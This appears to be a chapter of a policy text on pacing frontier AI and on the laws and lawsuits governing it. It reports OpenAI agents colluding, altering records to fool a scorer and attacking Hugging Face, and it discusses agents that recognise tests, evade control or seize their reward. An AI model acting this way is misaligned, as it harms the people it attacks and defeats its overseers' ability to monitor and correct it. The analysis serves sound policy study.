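Deciding whether to keep one system running is harder when the concern is how fast the whole field is moving. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that their companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They added that society "may need the option to buy time",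 but that nobody yet has the tools to deliberately slow development across all the leading companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

The AI workers described in Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause but do want the option of one. In terms of the off-switch game, they were asking for an off switch without specifying when to use it.

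The statement had 1,134 signatories at launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and more than 1,300 a week later. An unusual number of the most senior researchers signed, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind and co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed. According to a count quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

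Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement as companies. Anthropic said its own research suggested that such tools were needed. OpenAI said it believed AI development might "at some point in the future" accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that the company had helped shape the wording. A company can easily endorse a statement that commits it to nothing in the present. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of extinction from AI, complained that the wording played down the danger. Mowshowitz thought stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures.

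### Why a company hesitates to slow alone

The main difficulty, which the signatories themselves stated, is that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by defecting, although both would be better off if both cooperated.

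Suppose, in the earlier calculation, that a company which stops its system also loses customers worth 40, who move to a rival and never return. Stopping now yields −40 instead of 0, so the company keeps running until expected harm reaches 26 a week instead of 16. Between those two levels, it runs a system that it would have stopped if it had no rivals. If all the companies stopped together, the customers would have nowhere else to go and the threshold would return to 16. If the rival's product has the same fault, stopping alone also prevents less harm than the calculation suggests.

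The objection is stronger against long slowdowns than short ones. OpenAI stopped work on its research model and paused other training that summer without waiting for anyone else, and Anthropic survived almost three weeks without its best models. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement but added that companies should start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved. Amodei wants a "speed limit" on AI that builds its own successors written into law (Parekh 2026, in *AI*), and by December Anthropic was applying a 14-day version of it. Still, good intentions have not slowed releases much. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in the same month that Pachocki warned, in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

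Even if every American company slowed down, Chinese companies might not. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues argue in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that an American slowdown would also slow Chinese companies, since they would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. That would reduce the disadvantage of slowing down first but not remove it. Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making AI safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei thinks stopping development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead.

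Any such agreement would depend on verification, because a company that slows down needs some way to know that its rivals have done the same. Everyone could see on 12 June that Anthropic had withdrawn its models, but outsiders cannot see how fast a company is training its next model.

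## What laws and bills require

A company that slows down needs some assurance that its rivals will too, and a law can provide part of that assurance. By December 2026, the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had all passed laws covering the most capable AI models. These laws mostly govern how developers test their models, what they publish and how quickly they report accidents, and they leave developers almost entirely free to choose what their models are trained to optimise.

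### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sorts AI systems by what people use them for. Its high-risk category includes systems for hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement, as well as AI built into products such as medical devices. Under Article 14, the companies that provide these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to:

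- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

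In a case like the hospital programme, Article 14 would help a doctor who disagreed with one patient's score, but not help the doctor notice that thousands of scores were too low for one group. To address that, the Act separately requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance for as long as it is in use.

The Act also partly addresses whether to keep a faulty system running. A provider with reason to think that its high-risk system breaks the rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. Because correction is one of the options, the provider may be able to repair the system while customers keep using it. An organisation that uses the system, however, must suspend it if there is reason to think that it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. This duty covers only risks beyond what is reasonable for the system's purpose, which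 leaves some room to weigh the benefits.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus took effect six days earlier and delayed them. According to the National Law Review, the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems is 2 December 2027. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products, and explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the requirements took effect. Companies can hardly prove that people can "effectively" oversee a system until someone defines what that means in practice. But once a standard defines it, some companies will aim to meet the standard and think no further about oversight.

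### General-purpose models with systemic risk

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The strictest rules cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including attempts to make them misbehave. Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the models and their hardware against attack.

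The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that details how companies can comply with the EU AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Signatories must assess four risks for every covered model: loss of control, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people.

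The code lists deception, self-replication, resistance to having goals changed, and misalignment with what people intend among the possible sources of loss of control. Developers also have to consider whether a model tends to collude with other AI systems, as OpenAI's agents did a year later.

Signatories decide in advance how much risk they will accept and explain why. If a model poses more risk than that, they must reduce the risk or else restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market. They generally have to bring in independent evaluators. Their tests must guard against a model that deliberately hides its abilities. The first report of a serious incident is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach, the deadline is 5 days.

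Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules through its AI Office. It can demand documents, conduct its own evaluation of a model, and require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the Digital Omnibus also expanded the AI Office's enforcement role.

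The Act may not have covered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. They ran on a research model that OpenAI had not released, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. The Act more plausibly covered the other agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The EU regulates AI largely as a product, so its powers are weakest while a developer is still training and testing a model, which is when this attack took place.

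### California, New York and Illinois

The state laws focus more on what happens inside the developer. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, came first, and the other two borrow heavily from it. SB 53 covers "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, which is ten times the EU's threshold (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Its most extensive duties apply to large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million.

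A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must follow it. The framework has to cover risks from the developer's internal use of its models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer must also send the state a summary of its assessments of those internal risks, normally every three months. With each new frontier model, it must publish the results of its risk assessments and explain to what extent outside evaluators took part. Employees who work on these risks can report serious dangers without retaliation.

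SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Public Act 104-0538*, the enacted form of SB 315, use the same figures.

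| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after reasonable grounds to believe it happened | 72 hours after learning of it |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
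| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The Illinois deadlines and penalties come from a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft. The main thing Illinois adds is the audit, which Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes as the first state requirement of its kind. California requires developers to describe their approach to using outside assessors but does not require them to hire any.

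New York also requires a form of registration. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The statement covers the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts, but not how it trains its models. A developer that fails to file can face a penalty of $1,000 a day, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (2026). Large developers also share the cost of the office that oversees them.

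California's penalties are small for the companies concerned. The maximum for one violation is $1 million, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $50 billion. The EU's maximum for the same developer would be $1.5 billion. Smaller frontier developers in California must also report incidents, but SB 53's civil penalties apply only to large ones.

SB 53 also relies on promises that developers write for themselves. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that the law requires very little, because a company only has to adopt a safety plan of its choice, follow it and be honest about it. A company can therefore make compliance easier and reduce its legal risk by promising less.

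There is also no systematic way to check whether a company is keeping its promises. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, points out that California will have to depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois audits should help, but an auditor who only checks whether a company follows its own framework would not discover that the framework is weak.

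### When a developer has to report a loss of control

The state laws require reports only of "critical safety incidents", and a loss of control usually counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody. It also caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it was probably not a catastrophe in the legal sense either.

One other reporting category might have covered the OpenAI incident. A developer must report a model that uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, unless the deception happened in a test designed to bring it out. OpenAI's agents altered records and disguised how they had obtained their answers, in a test meant to measure hacking skill rather than deception. But they were mostly trying to fool a scorer, which may not count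 as deceiving the developer. It is therefore debatable whether the most serious known incident of its kind had to be reported.

The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the length of the deadline. OpenAI's staff found the agents' message board on 27 June. If that discovery had counted as a critical safety incident, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 30 June, well before the attack. California's 15-day deadline would have expired on 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. But the takeover of an internal service is even less likely to meet the definition than the attack, so in practice neither deadline would have started.

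All these reporting deadlines also depend on what the developer knows. A company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents to report than one that hardly monitors them. SB 53 reduces this problem by requiring a framework for identifying and responding to incidents, but the company decides how thorough that framework is.

### The voluntary federal framework

No federal law is comparable to the state ones. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that gives the US government access to top models for up to 30 days before their release. The order explicitly rules out a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that such a requirement exists in practice. It cites the June directive that led Anthropic to withdraw two models, and OpenAI's decision to limit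 the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The framework is hard to compare with the other rules because little about it is public. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials look for signs that a model evades control or only for dangerous skills such as hacking. Because the framework concerns access before release, it would do little about a model that causes harm during its developer's own tests.

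Federal law could still displace the state rules. SB 53 does not apply where a federal law overrides it, and California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The first page of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Both laws are much older and more general than any AI law, and neither requires 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage.

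The unfair competition law covers business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled customers and the public by assuring them that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that the company removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, tested them in an environment with known weaknesses, and missed or ignored signs that agents had got out. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a whole community, and Californian local governments have used this concept against lead paint makers. Bonta applies it to the danger that unsafe AI experiments pose to any computer connected to the internet.

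A central claim in Bonta's case is that the attack was foreseeable. OpenAI could answer that nobody can predict what a particular agent will do, and the research on over-optimisation partly supports that. But a company can know that a type of test is dangerous without knowing which run will go wrong, and the warnings OpenAI's own staff received in May and June strengthen Bonta's claim.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and pay civil penalties. He also wants the company to give up any profits from its risky practices, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Such an order could affect how OpenAI tests its models far more than a $1 million penalty would. However, a court would have to decide what counts as adequate monitoring of an AI agent, which specialists have not settled.

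OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since the attack the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. He added that it would keep sharing information with the attorney general's office.

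Bonta disputes that last point, and alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than blog posts, public information and redacted messages. He also says OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These evidently weren't losses of control as Bengio and colleagues define the term, since OpenAI could still run its business and stop its agents. Without a description of each case, it is impossible to know how many were serious.

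Four advocacy groups brought a broader case four days before Bonta did. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the groups want to halt all further development. They rely on the same unfair competition law as Bonta. A judge may well hesitate to stop a whole industry under a statute written for ordinary business misconduct.

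At least eight states are also suing OpenAI over ChatGPT itself, alleging among other things that it harms young and vulnerable users while pretending to be agreeable and compassionate. These cases come closer to challenging what a system is trained to optimise, because training a chatbot on users' approval rewards it for seeming agreeable. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it.

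### A proposal to ban long-term planning agents

The laws described so far allow developers to build any model as long as they manage the risks. *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in Science in 2024 by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, proposes that governments go further by prohibiting developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and controlling the resources needed to build them. The co-authors include Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who also worked on the off-switch game.

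A long-term planning agent is designed to prefer the plan it expects to best advance its goal over a long period. The clearest example is an agent trained by reinforcement learning to collect as much reward as possible. People who control the reward can withhold it, so the agent could collect more by taking that control from them, if it ever had the chance.

An agent that plans further ahead has more to gain from securing its reward. Suppose an agent receives 1 point of reward a day, and each day there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that people will cut it off permanently. It can expect about 9.95 of a possible 10 points over ten days, but only about 973 of a possible 3,650 over ten years. Giving up 5 points to secure the reward permanently would therefore leave a ten-day planner worse off and a ten-year planner much better off. The ten-year planner would gain on average even if a failed attempt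 meant losing all its reward, as long as its chance of success was more than about 27%.

Cohen and colleagues also argue that testing cannot solve the problem. An agent capable of escaping control may recognise a test and behave well until it is over. A test realistic enough to fool it would have to give it a real opportunity to escape, which would itself be dangerous. For such agents, a duty to evaluate the model, like the one in Article 55, provides either false reassurance or a new hazard. Although OpenAI's agents were much less capable than the ones Cohen and colleagues have in mind, they began their attack inside a test.

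The argument assumes that the agent is trying to maximise reward over a long period. Evidence is mixed on whether training makes today's agents seek reward, and most training tasks last hours or days, not years. Critics of instrumental convergence would add that an agent may have some reason to seize control, but not enough to do it.

The ban would also be difficult to enforce because regulators would have to estimate, before seeing whether an agent was dangerous, how much computing power or which existing models would be enough to build a dangerous one. Too low a limit would ban useful agents, while dangerous ones would fall outside the ban if the limit were too high or engineers found methods that needed less computing power.

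### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. It has not become law. Sanders repeated the call for a ban in a Senate speech in early December.

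The magazine Reason criticises the breadth of the bill in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The precursor traits are the hardest part to get right. Lawmakers have to name early signs of superintelligence, because a ban that applied only once it existed would come too late to be enforced. But a trait that appears early enough to be a useful warning is likely to appear in some ordinary products as well. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. This ban would affect fewer products, but it would also affect the daily work of AI companies, where models already help to develop their successors.

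Bans on particular uses of AI are much easier to write than rules on dangerous capabilities. Since 2 December 2026, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the EU AI Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual abuse material involving children, or intimate images of people without their consent. An official can recognise such an image, but there is no equally clear way to recognise a dangerous capability before it does damage.

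### Rules that depend on tests

Goodhart's law applies to regulation whenever a company can satisfy a rule by scoring well on a test. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that most AI oversight has this weakness. Developers learn what evaluators look for, public benchmarks leak into training data, and models adapt to test conditions. A better benchmark helps only until developers optimise for it too.

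The essay credits the EU AI Act with monitoring systems after their release, but raises the question of what regulators should do when that monitoring becomes predictable or no longer tracks the danger it is meant to track. It also argues against reducing several kinds of risk to one score or category, because a model can become safer in one respect and less safe in another.

The argument affects some of these rules more than others:

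| What the rule relies on | Where it appears | How it could fail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standardised model evaluations | EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers train for the known tests, or models recognise them |
| The company's own framework | SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The company promises only what is easy to do |
| Computing power used in training | EU and state thresholds | Better methods produce dangerous models with less training |
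| Reports of actual harm | State incident rules | Reports come late, or not at all if nobody is looking |
| A general duty, judged in court | California's lawsuit | The decision comes years later and is hard to predict |

Lawmakers use computing power as a proxy metric for danger because regulators can measure it before anyone has tested the model. But it misses some ways of making a model more capable. SB 53, for example, counts the computing power used for later rounds of training, but not what the model uses while working on a task. A company could therefore stay below the threshold by training a smaller model and letting it run for longer on each task.

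Deaths and large financial losses are much harder to game than test results, because a company gains nothing by training a model to do well on them and cannot easily hide them. The essay's claim that every metric becomes unreliable when optimised hard enough is therefore too sweeping. But a law that applies only after such harm occurs comes too late to prevent it. For early warning, regulators have to use tests or similar signs, which developers can optimise.

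Keeping tests secret makes it harder for developers to train their systems to pass them. This may give the federal framework an advantage over the EU's published methods, but outsiders cannot check whether a secret test measures anything important.

*Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* recommends that regulators examine their own tests as carefully as they examine AI systems. Signs that a test may be failing include scores that suddenly approach the maximum, leading models that all score about the same, and performance that improves on the test but not in use. The paper also recommends that evaluators with different interests check one another's work, and that every major evaluation framework expire unless someone shows that it still works.

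Neither the AI Act nor SB 53 sets an expiry date for its tests, but both provide for review of thresholds that may become outdated. The European Commission can change the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update SB 53's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company meets those definitions. New York's new office may recommend changes to the RAISE Act in annual reports from 2028.

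The essay also proposes that oversight should specify a procedure instead of a target number. Engineers, independent researchers and the people affected would regularly discuss who is being harmed and what would count as evidence of failure. This would be harder to game than a score, but a company could still hold every required meeting without changing anything. TikTok carried out the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act requires and still measured its safety tools by how many people had adopted them.

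### Whether any rule reviews the choice of metric

The annexes of the EU AI Act come closest to requiring a review of the metric itself. The provider of a high-risk system must document what the system is designed to optimise for and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate. Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what their data measure. Under these rules, the developer of the hospital algorithm would have had to write that the algorithm predicted cost, and that the developer assumed cost reflected patients' need for care. Someone reading both statements might have asked whether the assumption was true for Black patients.

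The rule does not always require anyone outside the company to read these documents. For most stand-alone high-risk systems, providers check their own compliance before selling the system, and the authorities see the documents only if they ask. Providers must explain the metric but do not have to give evidence that it tracks the intended goal. The rule does not apply until December 2027.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must likewise document what a model is designed to optimise for, and give that document to the AI Office on request. This duty already applies. In principle, the AI Office could use this power to ask a company how much weight its training gives to users' approval, or whether it rewards agents for reporting that a task is impossible. The Act does not oblige the Office to ask, and a description such as "helpfulness as judged by human raters" would reveal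 very little.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no comparable duty. A developer could comply with both laws while training a model on a score that rewards cheating, as long as it published its framework, followed it and reported any critical incident. The framework would have to address the resulting danger only if it was large enough to count as catastrophic.

The Digital Services Act has gone furthest in practice. In a preliminary finding based on the Act's general duty to reduce risks, the European Commission told TikTok that it should stop using viewing time as a signal in its feed. That duty covers large online platforms and search engines, so a regulator who suspected a similar fault in an AI agent's reward would need another way to find it.
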